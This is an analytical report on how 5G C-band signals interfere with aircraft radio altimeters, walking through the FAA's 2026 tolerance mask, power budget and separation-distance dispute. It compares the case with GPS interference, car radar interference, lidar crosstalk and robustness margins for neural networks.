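They are even weaker evidence of what would happen at full power, since they date from the years of voluntary limits and restricted landings. From 2023 the FAA also required many aircraft to have more tolerant altimeters for certain operations. An altimeter can work normally right up to its interference threshold, so failures do not increase in proportion to power. Suppose that an altimeter tolerates −30 dBm per megahertz and receives −35 on a certain approach. It will work every time. If the carrier then raises its power by 10 dB, the altimeter will receive −25 and may fail every time, even after years without trouble at the lower power.

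In January 2026, the FAA said that terrain warning and collision avoidance systems might not work reliably near base stations operating in the Lower C-band, even after the earlier modifications.

### What each side can fairly claim

The carriers can reasonably argue that RTCA's assessment overstated the danger to airliners, that the radios they installed leaked very little into the altimeters' band, that aircraft overhead receive much less power than phones on the ground, and that the FAA's counts list possible cases rather than confirmed ones. But neither tests nor experience has shown that existing altimeters are safe at the full power the FCC allowed in 2020.

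Some approved and widely used altimeters failed in bench tests at interference levels that a legal base station could produce nearby, and the case for concern was strongest for light aircraft and helicopters. Aviation groups were therefore right that the FCC's frequency gap did not by itself protect every aircraft. However, the evidence does not show that the worst altimeter model was typical, and the unexplained reports do not prove that 5G was already causing dangerous errors.

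Neither side can say how often interference would occur at full power. An estimate would require each altimeter model's tolerance, the number of aircraft that carry it, and the 5G signal along the approaches they fly. NTIA's laboratory has released its signal measurements, but AVSI published its tolerance thresholds without naming the altimeter models, so outsiders cannot match them to aircraft. The FAA is better placed to make the estimate because it has the main manufacturers' data.

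## How large the safety margin should be

For its July 2026 rule, the FAA assumed a base station transmitting at the highest legal power, straight at an aircraft 35 feet away, and checked whether a new altimeter would still work. It did this without waiting for an estimate of how often interference would occur. It also required a safety margin, which is extra tolerance in case the calculation is wrong. How large the margin needs to be depends on how pessimistic the rest of the calculation already is.

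### What a new altimeter must withstand

The interference tolerance mask gives the power per square metre and per megahertz that the altimeter must tolerate at its antenna at heights up to 500 feet. The FAA states the figures in decibels relative to one watt, and the last column converts them to watts.

| Frequency (MHz) | Required tolerance (dB) | In watts |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000–4,150 | 9.5 | 8.9 |
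| 4,150–4,160 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 4,160–4,170 | −1 | 0.79 |
| 4,170–4,180 | −7 | 0.20 |
| 4,180–4,190 | −17 | 0.02 |
| 4,190–4,200 | −34 | 0.0004 |
| 4,200–4,400 (altimeters' own band) | −82 | 0.000000006 |
| 4,400–4,410 | −33 | 0.0005 |
| 4,410–4,430 | −21 | 0.008 |
| 4,430–4,440 | −8 | 0.16 |
| 4,440–4,450 | −1 | 0.79 |
| 4,450–4,460 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 4,460–5,600 | 9.5 | 8.9 |

Carriers may transmit up to 4,140 MHz, so their main signals fall in the first row. The requirement drops steeply after the first row because a filter can only change gradually, across a range of frequencies, from blocking a neighbour's signal to passing the altimeter's own.

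The FAA set these values at the limit of current technology, then checked what users of neighbouring bands could transmit under them. In *Radio Altimeter Technical and Policy Developments*, an FAA paper for an ICAO panel, Hogestad (2026) writes that stronger signals could permanently damage the first stages of a receiver or cause arcing inside its filter. A steeper filter can also make an altimeter less accurate, because it delays some frequencies more than others and the altimeter measures height by timing an echo. Each nanosecond of uncorrected delay adds 15 centimetres to the measured height. Redman and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and the rejection of signals outside the band.

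The proposed limits were based partly on estimates of what altimeters can achieve. After the comment period closed, Honeywell reported that its tests cast doubt on the proposed figure for 4,170 to 4,180 MHz, and the FAA lowered it by 6 dB. No carrier will transmit there, so the change did little harm. The EU's aviation safety agency had suggested waiting until the industry finished validating its own draft standard, which was due in September 2026. The FAA declined because the altimeter makers doing that work supported the mask and a delay would have put the 2030 deadline at risk.

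The Joint Aviation Community calculates that, between 3.98 and 4.1 GHz, the mask is 49.5 dB above what altimeters already upgraded for the Lower C-band can withstand, an improvement of about 90,000 times in power.

### The FAA's power budget

Engineers call this kind of calculation a power budget. They start with the transmitter's power, subtract the losses along the way and add allowances for uncertainty. The FAA calculated one budget for the carriers' main signal, in the adjacent band, and another for the unwanted emissions that fall inside the altimeters' band.

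| Step | Adjacent band | Altimeters' band |
|---|---|---|
| Highest permitted emission (dBm per MHz) | 65 | −28.4 |
| Half of it, in one polarization (dBm per MHz) | 62 | −31.4 |
| Strength at 35 feet (dB relative to 1 W/m² per MHz) | 0.4 | −93 |
| Safety margin (dB) | 6 | 6 |
| Allowance for several transmitters (dB) | none | 5 |
| Total | 6.4 | −82 |
| Required tolerance | 9.5 | −82 |
| Left over (dB) | 3.1 | 0 |

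The 65 dBm in the first row is the power that an antenna radiating equally in all directions would need to match the strength of the real antenna's strongest beam. The FAA assumes that the base station sends half its power in each of two polarizations, which are perpendicular orientations of the radio wave. An altimeter's antenna picks up only one orientation, so the power in the budget is halved to 62 dBm, or about 1,585 watts per megahertz.

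At 35 feet, or 10.67 metres, that power has spread over a sphere with an area of about 1,430 square metres. Dividing one by the other gives 1.1 watts per square metre, which is 0.4 dB above one watt. In decibels the same step is

$$S = P - 30 - 10\log_{10}(4\pi) - 20\log_{10}(d)$$

where $P$ is the transmitted power in dBm per megahertz, $d$ is the distance in metres, and the 30 converts milliwatts to watts. With the 6 dB margin the total is 6.4. The altimeter must withstand 9.5, so 3.1 dB remain.

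That remainder gives less protection than it appears to. If a base station put all its power into one polarization, the altimeter would receive 3 dB more and the total would reach 9.4 dB. The Joint Aviation Community had concluded that carriers would need no rule about polarization if the FCC stopped at 4,140 MHz, as it later did. If the FCC had gone up to 4,160 MHz, where the mask is 3 dB lower, even a signal split evenly between polarizations would have used up almost all of the margin.

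Inside the altimeters' own band, an altimeter that just passes the test has its 6 dB of margin and no other reserve. Working backwards from −82 through the same steps gives −28.4 dBm, which is the FCC's new emission limit, so the limit exactly matches the mask.

The formula also shows why current altimeters cannot stay in use. The least resistant of the altimeters upgraded for the Lower C-band tolerate −40 dB just above 3.98 GHz, according to the FAA's proposal in the Federal Register (2026). For a full-power signal to weaken to that level with a 6 dB margin, the aircraft would have to stay about 2.2 kilometres from the transmitter, measured along the beam.

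### What the 6 dB is meant to cover

Six decibels is a factor of four in power. Because a signal weakens with the square of distance, halving the distance to a transmitter, for example from 35 feet to 17.5 feet, also quadruples the received power. An altimeter with this margin should therefore keep working if a base station radiates four times its documented power or if the aircraft comes to half the assumed distance, but not if both happen at once.

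The FAA's main worry is that nobody builds base stations to aviation safety standards. A faulty or badly configured station may exceed its limits, and the carrier doesn't have to show that this is as unlikely as an aircraft part failing. Hogestad also mentions unknown problems inside the altimeter system, and the rest of the margin is for things nobody has thought of.

The FAA took its 6 dB margin from ICAO's spectrum handbook, which recommends 6 to 10 dB for aeronautical safety systems, rather than adding up measured uncertainties. Hogestad explains that the FAA chose the bottom of the range because it was working directly with spectrum regulators and users. It also had little choice, because no altimeter the industry can currently make could accommodate both a 10 dB margin and full-power 5G at 35 feet. With 10 dB, the adjacent-band total would be 10.4, almost a decibel over the mask, and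 the total inside the altimeters' band would be 4 dB over.

No commenter on the FAA's proposal asked for a different figure. NATA (2026), which represents aviation businesses, supported both the 6 dB margin and the 35 feet. European spectrum authorities use the same minimum margin. In the ECC's study of 5G below 3.8 GHz, CEPT, the ECC's parent body, considers a result sufficient if it leaves at least 6 dB.

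The argument was about where to put the margin. The mask includes the margin, so a reader who sees 9.5 may conclude that 9.5 is an acceptable level of interference. The pilots' union feared that people outside aviation would treat the mask as a limit on their own emissions and use up the margin. It wanted the FAA to publish the expected interference environment, while the Joint Aviation Community wanted the mask lowered by 6 dB and the margin added in guidance. The FAA kept the higher numbers because it can regulate only the aircraft and cannot use guidance to require more than the rule does. The union's worry seems reasonable, because a foreign regulator that copies the mask without the analysis behind it could license transmitters up to the level at which altimeters fail.

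### 35 feet or 300 feet

By February 2026, CTIA (2026) had told the FCC that the wireless and aviation industries agreed on key technical details. But Broadband Breakfast's *Wireless, Aviation Industries Still Disagree on Some Proposed Upper C-band Rules* reported that CTIA disputed several assumptions in the FAA's safety analysis. Of these, the separation distance affects the result most.

CTIA wanted the FAA to assume 300 feet of horizontal separation. It took that figure from an FAA circular on obstacles around airports, which recommends that an aircraft with a failed engine stay at least that far to the side of anything outside the airport boundary. CTIA also proposed 50 feet of vertical separation, citing European rules and earlier assessments of the Lower C-band. It had told the FCC that the FAA's parameters could restrict the band "without any real world safety benefit".

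The table applies the FAA's formula to the distances that came up in the dispute. It keeps the 6 dB margin throughout and the 5 dB for several transmitters inside the altimeters' band.

| Distance | Where the figure comes from | Adjacent signal (dB) | Left over, adjacent band (dB) | Left over, altimeters' band (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ft | Lockheed Martin, for drones | 11.3 | −7.8 | −10.9 |
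| 35 ft | FAA | 0.4 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 45 ft | Closest antenna to the centre of some heliports | −1.7 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| 50 ft | CTIA, vertical | −2.7 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| 200 ft | FAA circular, inside an airport | −14.7 | 18.2 | 15.1 |
| 300 ft | CTIA, horizontal | −18.2 | 21.7 | 18.7 |

Moving from 35 to 300 feet weakens the signal by 18.7 dB, a factor of about 73. CTIA had little to gain from this in the adjacent band, where full power already passes at 35 feet. Inside the altimeters' band, the greater distance would have allowed an emission limit 73 times looser for a mast beside the aircraft. In practice, the dispute over distance was therefore about how well base stations must filter their emissions. It hardly affected the altimeters, which had to be as good as the industry could make them regardless.

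CTIA's vertical figure is much closer to the FAA's. At 50 feet the signal is only 3.1 dB weaker than at 35 feet, so most of the relief CTIA wanted depended on aircraft never passing close beside a mast.

The FAA gave several reasons for keeping 35 feet. US rules on engine failure require 35 feet of vertical clearance, and the European ones do not apply. The circular that CTIA cited recommends only 200 feet inside an airport, where there may also be base stations. Heliport guidance allows an antenna 45 feet from the centre of the pad for some smaller helicopters that carry altimeters. Below 35 feet, collision becomes the main danger. The FAA puts half the wingspan of the smallest transport aeroplanes at about 35 feet, and the altimeter is near the middle of the fuselage, so the wing would hit an antenna to the side before the altimeter came within that distance of it.

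Lockheed Martin asked for a more conservative distance than 35 feet, but only one of its two examples, a drone, supports a shorter distance. Its other example was that many airliners have wingspans greater than 35 feet. A long wing keeps the altimeter farther from the mast, so 35 feet is already cautious for a large aircraft.

Brazil's aviation authority had also found 35 feet too cautious in an earlier assessment, according to the aircraft maker Embraer. The FAA replied that Brazil had considered a narrower question, as the FAA itself had for the Lower C-band. Those assessments covered operations in which a misleading height would create a danger, but not the altimeter's value when something else has already gone wrong.

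It is much harder to set a boundary for the second task, terrain warning. On a normal approach, obstacle rules keep aircraft well away from masts, as the FAA acknowledges in its own proposal. But a terrain warning is meant for a flight that has strayed from its route and is too low, and nobody can predict how far from a mast that flight will be. CTIA's 300 feet fairly describes where aircraft are supposed to be, but the FAA's choice makes more sense for this alarm.

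The same reasoning led the FAA to reject a cheaper altimeter that some avionics companies had proposed for private aircraft. It would shut itself off when it detected interference from the neighbouring band. This would prevent undetected errors and cost less than making the altimeter fully tolerant of interference. But the pilot would lose the altimeter near base stations, where its warnings might still be needed, and the aircraft's other systems would have to handle its loss.

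### Worst places and typical conditions

The Federal Register text states that typical interference "will be considerably less" than the budget assumes. A base station usually points its beam away from an aircraft overhead, and the altimeter's ground-facing antenna is usually insensitive in the direction of a mast alongside the aircraft. If each effect reduced interference by 10 dB, an illustrative figure, the real margin in most encounters would be far above 6 dB.

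CTIA asked the FAA to include the antenna's lower sensitivity to the side in the analysis and to assume that the aircraft banks by no more than 25 degrees. Banking matters because it tilts the antenna's sensitive direction up towards a mast on one side. The European study that CEPT summarises similarly assumed roll angles of up to 15 degrees and base station beams at or below the horizon.

The FAA left out both bank angle and antenna direction. The FCC's power limit is the same in every direction, including above the horizon, and the mask applies to a signal from any angle. To account for directions in which the antenna is less sensitive, the FAA would have had to write antenna requirements into the mask and work out how steeply every type of aircraft banks in every kind of operation. Because the budget assumes the antenna at its most sensitive, an airline can usually fit a new altimeter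 without retesting or replacing the old antenna.

In theory, a probability model would be fairer to the wireless carriers. Redman and colleagues decided against one because both systems are complex and changeable and the safety standard is so strict. An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose an airliner passes within 35 feet of a mast on one flight in 100,000, the beam points at it one time in 50, and its altimeter antenna faces the mast one time in 20. If these are independent, all three coincide on one flight in 100 million, or about once in ten years of US airline traffic.

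Whether that is acceptable depends on how often such an encounter would end in a crash, which would need another estimate. The three conditions are probably not independent, because a pilot who has just seen a mast at close range will bank hard. An average over all flights would also hide one badly placed mast, which is why the FAA refuses to trade safety between locations. That objection is sound, but nobody can say how large the margin is once the worst cases for distance, beam, antenna and power are all combined.

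CTIA's data did change the budget on one point. Each carrier's main signal has its own frequencies, so the main signals from two transmitters on a tower do not add up within any one megahertz, but their unwanted emissions do because they all fall in the altimeters' band. The FAA had first assumed three base stations on one tower, plus emissions from the rest of the area equal to those of a fourth station, for a total 6 dB stronger than one station alone.

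CTIA replied that no allowance was necessary, citing a survey of nearly 12,500 sites in which more than 88% had one base station, just over 11% had two and only one tower had three. The FAA checked the carriers' own Lower C-band filings and found more than 230 locations with three transmitters. But it accepted that distant sources would not match a whole base station at 35 feet, and lowered the allowance to 5 dB. Three equal sources together are 4.8 dB stronger than one, so the new allowance covers three transmitters plus about a sixth of the power of a fourth.

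CTIA also pointed out that carriers have to mount base stations at different heights on a tower. This spacing reduces interference for an aircraft above the tower but makes little difference to one beside it. If three antennas are mounted 10 feet apart and the aircraft is level with the middle one and 35 feet away from it, the other two are 36.4 feet away and their signals are only 0.3 dB weaker.

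Height was the only dispute in which the aviation side wanted more than the FAA would accept. An altimeter becomes more sensitive as the aircraft climbs, because the echo is fainter, so it tolerates less interference in and near its own band. The Joint Aviation Community proposed extending the mask to the altimeter's full working height. The requirement to tolerate interference in and near the band would ease with height up to 5,000 feet and stay constant above that.

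The FAA answered that interference weakens faster than tolerance does, and the arithmetic supports this for a mast under the new 450-foot limit. The echo loses roughly 6 to 9 dB between 500 and 1,000 feet. An aircraft at 1,000 feet is at least 550 feet from the top of such a mast, where the signal is about 24 dB weaker than it is 35 feet away. In hilly terrain, a mast could be level with an aircraft that is high above the valley floor, but the FAA found little variation in the terrain close to existing Lower C-band antennas. The rule's gap above 500 feet would matter more if somebody later licensed a transmitter that is not on a mast.

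### A drone ten feet from the antenna

Lockheed Martin warned that an unmanned aircraft could fly within 10 feet of a base station. Without a margin, the adjacent signal reaches the mask at about 12 feet. At 10 feet, the formula gives 11.3 dB for that signal, which is 1.8 dB above the mask, or 7.8 dB above with the usual 6 dB margin. Inside the altimeters' band, one transmitter at the emission limit would use up the whole tolerance, leaving nothing for a margin or a second transmitter.

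These numbers are probably too high, because the formula treats the antenna as a point and tends to overstate the signal this close to a large panel antenna, where the beam has not fully formed. But a drone inspecting a mast might hover there for minutes, whereas an aeroplane would pass in a fraction of a second.

The FAA left most such drones out of the rule, which does not cover recreational flying or unmanned aircraft flown under part 107 (the existing rules for small drones) or part 108 (the proposed rules for flights beyond the operator's sight). The FAA's reason is that these aircraft do not currently carry radio altimeters, which are hard to fit into such a small space. If a manufacturer installs one, the FAA expects it to consider and address the radio environment when it seeks approval for the aircraft or its operation.

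That is a sensible way to avoid regulating equipment that does not exist. It also means the 35-foot distance reflects the aircraft that carry altimeters today. A company that later puts a radar altimeter on an inspection drone could buy a unit that meets the mask and still operate it outside the conditions the FAA analysed. An unmanned aircraft flying under part 91, the general operating rules, would have to meet the same mask as any other aircraft.

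### Could learned perception have a margin?

The FAA could add a 6 dB margin because the law limits how much power a neighbouring transmitter may emit, and engineers can use physics to predict how much of that power will reach an altimeter. They can also measure, in the same unit, how much power the altimeter can tolerate. The margin is the ratio of the tolerated power to the predicted power.

For neural networks, the closest thing to a measured tolerance is a certified robustness bound, a proof that no change to an input below a certain size can alter the output. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave a widely used one for image classifiers. Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer comes up with probability $p$, above one half, then no change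 smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can overturn it. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has strength 0.5 and the answer comes up 99% of the time. Then $R$ is about 1.16. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image contains 150,528 values, so the proof covers brightening the whole picture by 0.3%, which is less than one step on the usual 256-level scale. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size 1.73, which is larger than $R$, so the proof does not cover it.

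This certificate is mathematically stronger than anything available for an altimeter, because it covers every possible change of that size. But the camera's environment has no defined bounds. No authority limits how much a new shopfront may change the pixels in a passing camera's image, and such a limit would make no sense to a builder. Halving 1.16 would leave a 6 dB margin, because doubling the size of a change quadruples its power, but nobody has defined the threat the margin is supposed to cover. Other certificates cover changes in brightness, contrast or rotation, which are closer to quantities a city could regulate, but they usually handle only one or two kinds of change at a time.

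Corruption tests start from conditions in the surroundings. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known set. It applied 15 kinds of damage to test images, including fog, motion blur and sensor noise, each at five levels of severity, and measured a classifier's error rate. These conditions are much more like real driving conditions. But level three for fog does not correspond to a visibility in metres, and it has no fixed relation to level three for blur. A vehicle maker therefore cannot promise that its system will tolerate one level more than the street will produce.

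The results are also averages, which support only weak claims about rare errors. If a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent test images, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about three in 10,000. A test of that size cannot come close to showing that a system meets aviation's standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Altimeter engineers would face the same problem if they could only count errors, but they avoid much of it by using a physical model to predict what happens between the points they measured.

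Even an agreed unit and a legal limit may not be enough to set a safety margin. Both were feasible for the network that Thornton and colleagues trained on radio signals in 2025, since the signals around it are measured in decibels. The network greatly reduced height error on test signals, but that result does not establish a level of interference below which the height will always be right. A weak signal of an unfamiliar shape might cause a larger error than a strong one from the training set.

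A cap on the brightness of roadside signs is a more promising case for cameras, because a maker could test them at four times the cap, which would resemble a 6 dB margin. The maker would also have to test the whole range up to the cap, and vary the angles and backgrounds in all these tests, because less light may not always mean less trouble. A completely dazzled camera is easy to recognise as useless, but moderate glare might erase one lane marking and leave a picture that looks normal.

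Until somebody has a better measure, a camera system may have to stop giving an answer when conditions look wrong. The FAA rejected this option for altimeters, objecting that an altimeter that shuts off near base stations cannot improve safety there. But a car, unlike an aircraft on approach, can usually slow down while it waits for a clearer view.

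## Whether satellite navigation, car radar, lidar and cameras face the same problem

Like aircraft altimeters, other sensors depend on surroundings that other people control. The altimeter dispute is a useful guide to them only where the circumstances are similar. The facts that matter most in each case are who changed the surroundings, whether the change was lawful, whether that party could have given notice, and whether the sensor failed silently.

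### Ligado and GPS receivers

Ligado's planned ground network is the closest parallel to the conflict between 5G and altimeters, because it too would have transmitted lawfully on neighbouring frequencies. A GPS signal reaches the ground at about −130 dBm. A Ligado base station transmitting at the 9.5 watts the FCC approved in 2020 would deliver about −36 dBm to a receiver 100 metres away in open space, more than a billion times as much power. The gap between Ligado's transmissions and the satellite navigation band above them would have been 23 MHz, about a tenth of the gap between the Lower C-band and the altimeters.

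The Departments of Defense and Transportation opposed the licence. Congress then ordered an independent review in the defence authorisation act for 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). The National Academies' *Analysis of Potential Interference Issues Related to FCC Order 20-48* (2023), first released in September 2022, found that most receivers in phones and certified aircraft equipment could tolerate the network, but some high-precision receivers used in farming and surveying could suffer harmful interference.

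Congress had also asked which of two tests better guards against harm. One test counts interference as harmful once it worsens a receiver's signal-to-noise ratio by a set amount, usually one decibel. The other checks whether interference makes each device report a wrong position. The National Academies concluded that neither effectively reduces the risk. A transmitter can fail the noise test without ever causing a wrong position. The wireless industry made a similar objection to AVSI's strict failure criteria for altimeters. Measuring position errors avoids that problem but covers only the models tested.

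The Defense Department and Ligado both claimed that the review supported them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Defense Department said it confirmed that Ligado could harm military high-precision receivers, and called the FCC's protective measures "impractical, cost prohibitive, and possibly ineffective". Ligado emphasised that most receivers would not be harmed and described the rest as "very old and poorly designed". Both readings fit the findings, because the review did not set a limit on how many receivers could acceptably be affected.

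Ligado never built the ground network, so there is no record of how receivers would have behaved in service. A user would notice if a receiver lost its satellites and stopped giving a position, but a tractor or surveying instrument might give no sign that its reported position had drifted by a few centimetres.

Ligado has since entered bankruptcy and changed its plan. In December 2025 it applied to the FCC to add a satellite system carried on AST SpaceMobile's spacecraft, according to Ligado (2026). AST, whose satellites connect directly to ordinary phones, would fly 96 of them in low orbit using Ligado's spectrum. AST is providing $550 million to help Ligado repay its debts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Aviation Groups, Iridium Still Don't Like Ligado-AST Space Mobile Deal*.

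Opponents now object to Ligado's satellite plans as well as its ground network. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 90 organisations warned that the satellites would create new risks for GPS, according to Location Business News' *Satellite Safety Alliance urges reversal of Ligado order*. That summer the satellite operator Iridium still wanted the FCC to reject the deal. Other opponents asked the agency to revoke the 2020 permission for the ground network if it approved the satellites. Ligado is also still pursuing its claim against the US government, now $40 billion according to Location Business News' *Ligado, Inmarsat Settle Bankruptcy Dispute, Update on GPS Government Lawsuit*.

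The two sides still had not agreed on how to measure harm, even though GPS users had known of the plan for well over a decade.

### Jamming and spoofing near conflicts

Military forces and others interfere with satellite navigation on purpose. Jamming drowns out the satellites' signals with noise. Spoofing imitates those signals so that a receiver calculates a false position or time. A jammed receiver usually indicates that it has lost its position, but a successfully spoofed one shows the false position as valid.

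Interference with airliners' satellite navigation is often a side effect. A military unit may be trying to confuse drones or missiles that use the same signals. For the airline, this resembles the altimeter problem, because the party that changed the conditions had another purpose.

Counts of jamming and spoofing are large but vary by source. Industry data cited by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ in April 2026 put the number of incidents in 2024 at more than 430,000, affecting 700 to 1,350 flights a day. Airlines' counts for 2025 were 193% higher than for 2023. By March 2026, more than 700 flights in Gulf air corridors had encountered suspected spoofing.

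The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, counted only about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, according to an Aviation Week article summarised in RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). The summary also quotes an estimate that the true number of incidents is 50 times the number reported. That would mean about 300,000 incidents, which is of the same order as the industry total for the year before, but the comparison is rough because the industry total also includes jamming.

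GPS interference is not increasing everywhere. In Latvia, specialists cautiously reported an improvement in May 2026, although incidents remained far above pre-2022 levels, according to bb.lv's *Latvia Reports Hundreds of GPS Interferences in the Sky* (2026). But the affected area has spread. The International Air Transport Association's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026) lists airspace around Iceland, Greenland, Delhi, Mumbai and parts of Argentina and Brazil.

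The effects of satellite navigation spoofing may persist after an aircraft leaves the affected area. Every airliner broadcasts a code that indicates how far its reported position could be from its true one. A code of 7 or higher means within about 370 metres, and 0 means that no limit is known. Workshop material from ICAO (2026) covers 397 transatlantic flights that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. About 74% returned to 7 or higher once they left the affected area, and others recovered over Europe. About 10% (some 40 flights) were still broadcasting 0 when they reached the ocean.

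An altimeter overloaded by a 5G mast would normally recover once the aircraft had passed the mast, but a spoofed navigation system can stay unreliable for hours and thousands of kilometres after the aircraft leaves the affected area.

Spoofing also affects the terrain warning system. The older part of that system relies on the radio altimeter, while a newer part checks for terrain ahead by placing the aircraft's satellite position on a stored map. If that position is false, the system may issue a warning to climb when no hill is nearby, or fail to warn of one directly ahead. ICAO's material lists failure of ground-proximity warning among the effects.

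CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the association of air traffic control providers, opens with an incident from April 2024. An aircraft at 1,800 feet, in clear weather and with permission to land, was turning to line up with the runway when a ground-proximity alert sounded. The crew broke off the landing, and they were right to do so, because pilots train to react to that alarm before questioning it. But controllers do not expect the manoeuvre, and other aircraft may be nearby. If false alarms become routine, crews may also start to doubt real ones.

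Regulators, including EASA, say flying remains safe because aircraft have other ways to navigate, but EASA adds that disruption can reach well beyond conflict zones. After 13 EU governments asked for immediate action in June 2025, EASA and EUROCONTROL wrote the *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026). In July 2026, EASA revised its safety bulletin for the fourth time, adding standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use during interference (EASA, 2026).

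The reassurance holds for a single failure in otherwise normal conditions, but it is weaker when something else has already gone wrong. Experts quoted by ABC 17 News said that interference was not the primary cause of the Azerbaijan Airlines crash of December 2024 but had prevented the crew from landing where they intended. One of them thought the aircraft would very probably have landed an hour earlier without the interference.

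Airlines have little legal protection. Under the ITU's constitution, governments are free to run their military radio installations but must avoid harmful interference as far as possible. A government could publish a warning before an exercise, but it has good reason not to announce where and when it will jam an enemy's drones.

### Car radars that hear each other

Car radars at 76 to 81 GHz interfere with one another by accident. They measure distance with the same kind of frequency sweep as an FMCW altimeter, but each sweep lasts tens of microseconds instead of several milliseconds.

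A signal from another car enters the mixer along with the echoes. If one radar's frequency rises at a rate $\alpha_1$ and the other's at $\alpha_2$, the difference between them at time $t$ is

$$f(t) = f_0 + (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\,t$$

where $f_0$ is the difference at the start. What the radar reports depends mainly on whether the two rates match.

*Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources* (Longman, Mardiks and colleagues, 2026) includes tests at General Motors of a radar whose frequency rises by 26 MHz per microsecond for about 19 microseconds. Its receiver accepts signals within 25 MHz of the frequency it is transmitting. If the frequency of another car's radar rises by 10 MHz per microsecond, the difference between the two changes by 16 MHz per microsecond and crosses the receiver's 50 MHz window in about 3 microseconds. Such a short burst contains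 many frequencies, so the Fourier transform spreads it over many distances. This raises the noise level and can hide weak echoes.

If the two radars sweep at the same rate, the frequency difference between their signals stays constant and looks exactly like an echo. A matching sweep that arrives half a microsecond after the radar's own produces a difference of 13 MHz, which the radar registers as an object 75 metres away. The other radar must start its sweep within about one microsecond of the first, which would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time when sweeps repeat every 27.4 microseconds. The two must also stay synchronised from sweep to sweep, or the false object blurs into noise.

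Interference from another car's radar is much stronger than an echo from the same distance. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance because the signal spreads on the way out and again on the way back, while the direct signal spreads only once and weakens with the square. If two identical radars face each other 100 metres apart, and an ordinary car with a reflecting area of 10 square metres is beside one of them, the other radar receives a direct signal about 12,600 times stronger than the car's echo.

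The GM team placed up to 30 small radars around the radar being tested, both outdoors and in a chamber lined to absorb reflections. In one outdoor test, they put 15 of them 5 to 15 metres away to imitate more powerful radars 55 to 165 metres away. The noise rose by 6.5 dB, which cuts the maximum range by 31%. The range falls by a smaller proportion than the noise rises because range depends on the fourth root of power.

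A second radar did worse in another outdoor test. It could no longer detect a target at 180 metres once 12 interfering radars were on, and its maximum range fell from 200 metres to 80. Signal quality fell most when the team switched on the last ten radars, whose sweeps resembled those of the radar being tested.

The kind of error also depended on how the radar set its detection threshold. One model used a fixed threshold, and in the chamber it reported many objects that did not exist. Another raised its threshold as the noise increased, and it produced no such false alarms but missed some real objects. Either error can go unnoticed, since the radar shows a false detection as an object and a missed car as empty road. The rise in noise can be measured, however, so a radar could report that its range has shrunk.

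In the team's simulation of a six-lane motorway, the radar detected its target more than 95% of the time when traffic was light. In the worst cases, with most cars carrying seven radars, detection fell below 20%. Detection was worse in medium traffic than in heavy traffic because vehicles in a dense queue block one another's signals. These are forecasts for roads with many more radars than today's, and the team describes present interference as manageable.

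No single newcomer is responsible for interference between car radars. Each driver adds one lawful car, and regulators in the United States, the EU and Japan encourage more radar by requiring automatic emergency braking. A better filter would not help, because every car radar shares the same band. *Deep generative models for Bayesian inference on high-rate sensor data* attributes what it calls a "free-for-all situation" to the lack of standard waveforms.

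Only one of the four remedies GM simulated remained effective in dense traffic. It assigns each radar its own pattern of times and frequencies, which requires manufacturers to cooperate and cars to keep synchronised clocks. The team suggests satellite navigation as a source of the common time, but then jamming satellite navigation could also make the remedy for radar interference fail.

### What interference does to learned detectors

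GM's tests used conventional detection rules, and there is much less evidence on how radar interference affects neural networks. *Rad-R* (2026), which introduces raw radar recordings labelled with hardware faults, reports that no public benchmark shows how such faults affect learned perception. Tracing the effects of interference, which is not a hardware fault, would need the same kind of controlled recordings.

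*Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) reports a related test of a network trained to detect radar signals in spectrum shared with mobile phones. The network was right 88% of the time on data withheld from training. It rarely mistook anything else for radar but missed 21% of the radar signals. Without phone signals, accuracy stayed above 90% as the radar's strength varied, but it fell to about 75% when phone signals were strong and the radar was weak. The failure is relevant to car radar, although the test did not involve one, because the network's usual mistake was to report nothing when a signal was present.

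Other researchers train networks to remove the interference before detection. Ideally they would train on matched pairs, with the same scene recorded with and without interference. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RIME-Net*, explain that real traffic cannot supply such pairs, because a moment recorded with interference cannot be recorded again without it. Simulated pairs miss some of the variety of real roads. The paper's method learns from unmatched clean and disturbed recordings, but it still needs examples of the interference.

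The clearest real-world measurements concern lidar. A lidar times the return of its own laser pulses, and a pulse from another lidar that arrives while its receiver is active can register as a point at a false distance. Engineers call this crosstalk. In *SSCATeR*, Dow, Manduhu and colleagues (2025) recorded crosstalk between lidars on drones and ran the data through two neural networks trained to detect other drones.

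| | PillarNet | Aerial-PointPillars |
|---|---|---|
| False detections in total | 106 | 332 |
| False detections traced to crosstalk | 20 | 33 |
| Drones missed because of crosstalk | None found | None found |
| Precision with crosstalk | 94.2% | 83.6% |
| Precision without it | 95.2% | 85.0% |
| Loss of average precision | 0.037 points | 0.038 points |

Precision is the share of detections that are correct. Average precision, a broader score that also accounts for missed objects and the network's confidence, barely changed. The researchers judged by eye which false detections came from crosstalk, so the attributions are approximate.

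Direct crosstalk between lidars facing each other created many more stray points than reflected crosstalk, but the rates of false detections were similar, at 1.3% and 1.0% of frames for PillarNet. Dow and colleagues think this is because direct pulses looked far brighter than the drones in the training data, while reflected pulses had about the right brightness. A small disturbance that resembles a real object can therefore do nearly as much harm as a large one that doesn't. This is another reason a single scale of strength works poorly for learned systems.

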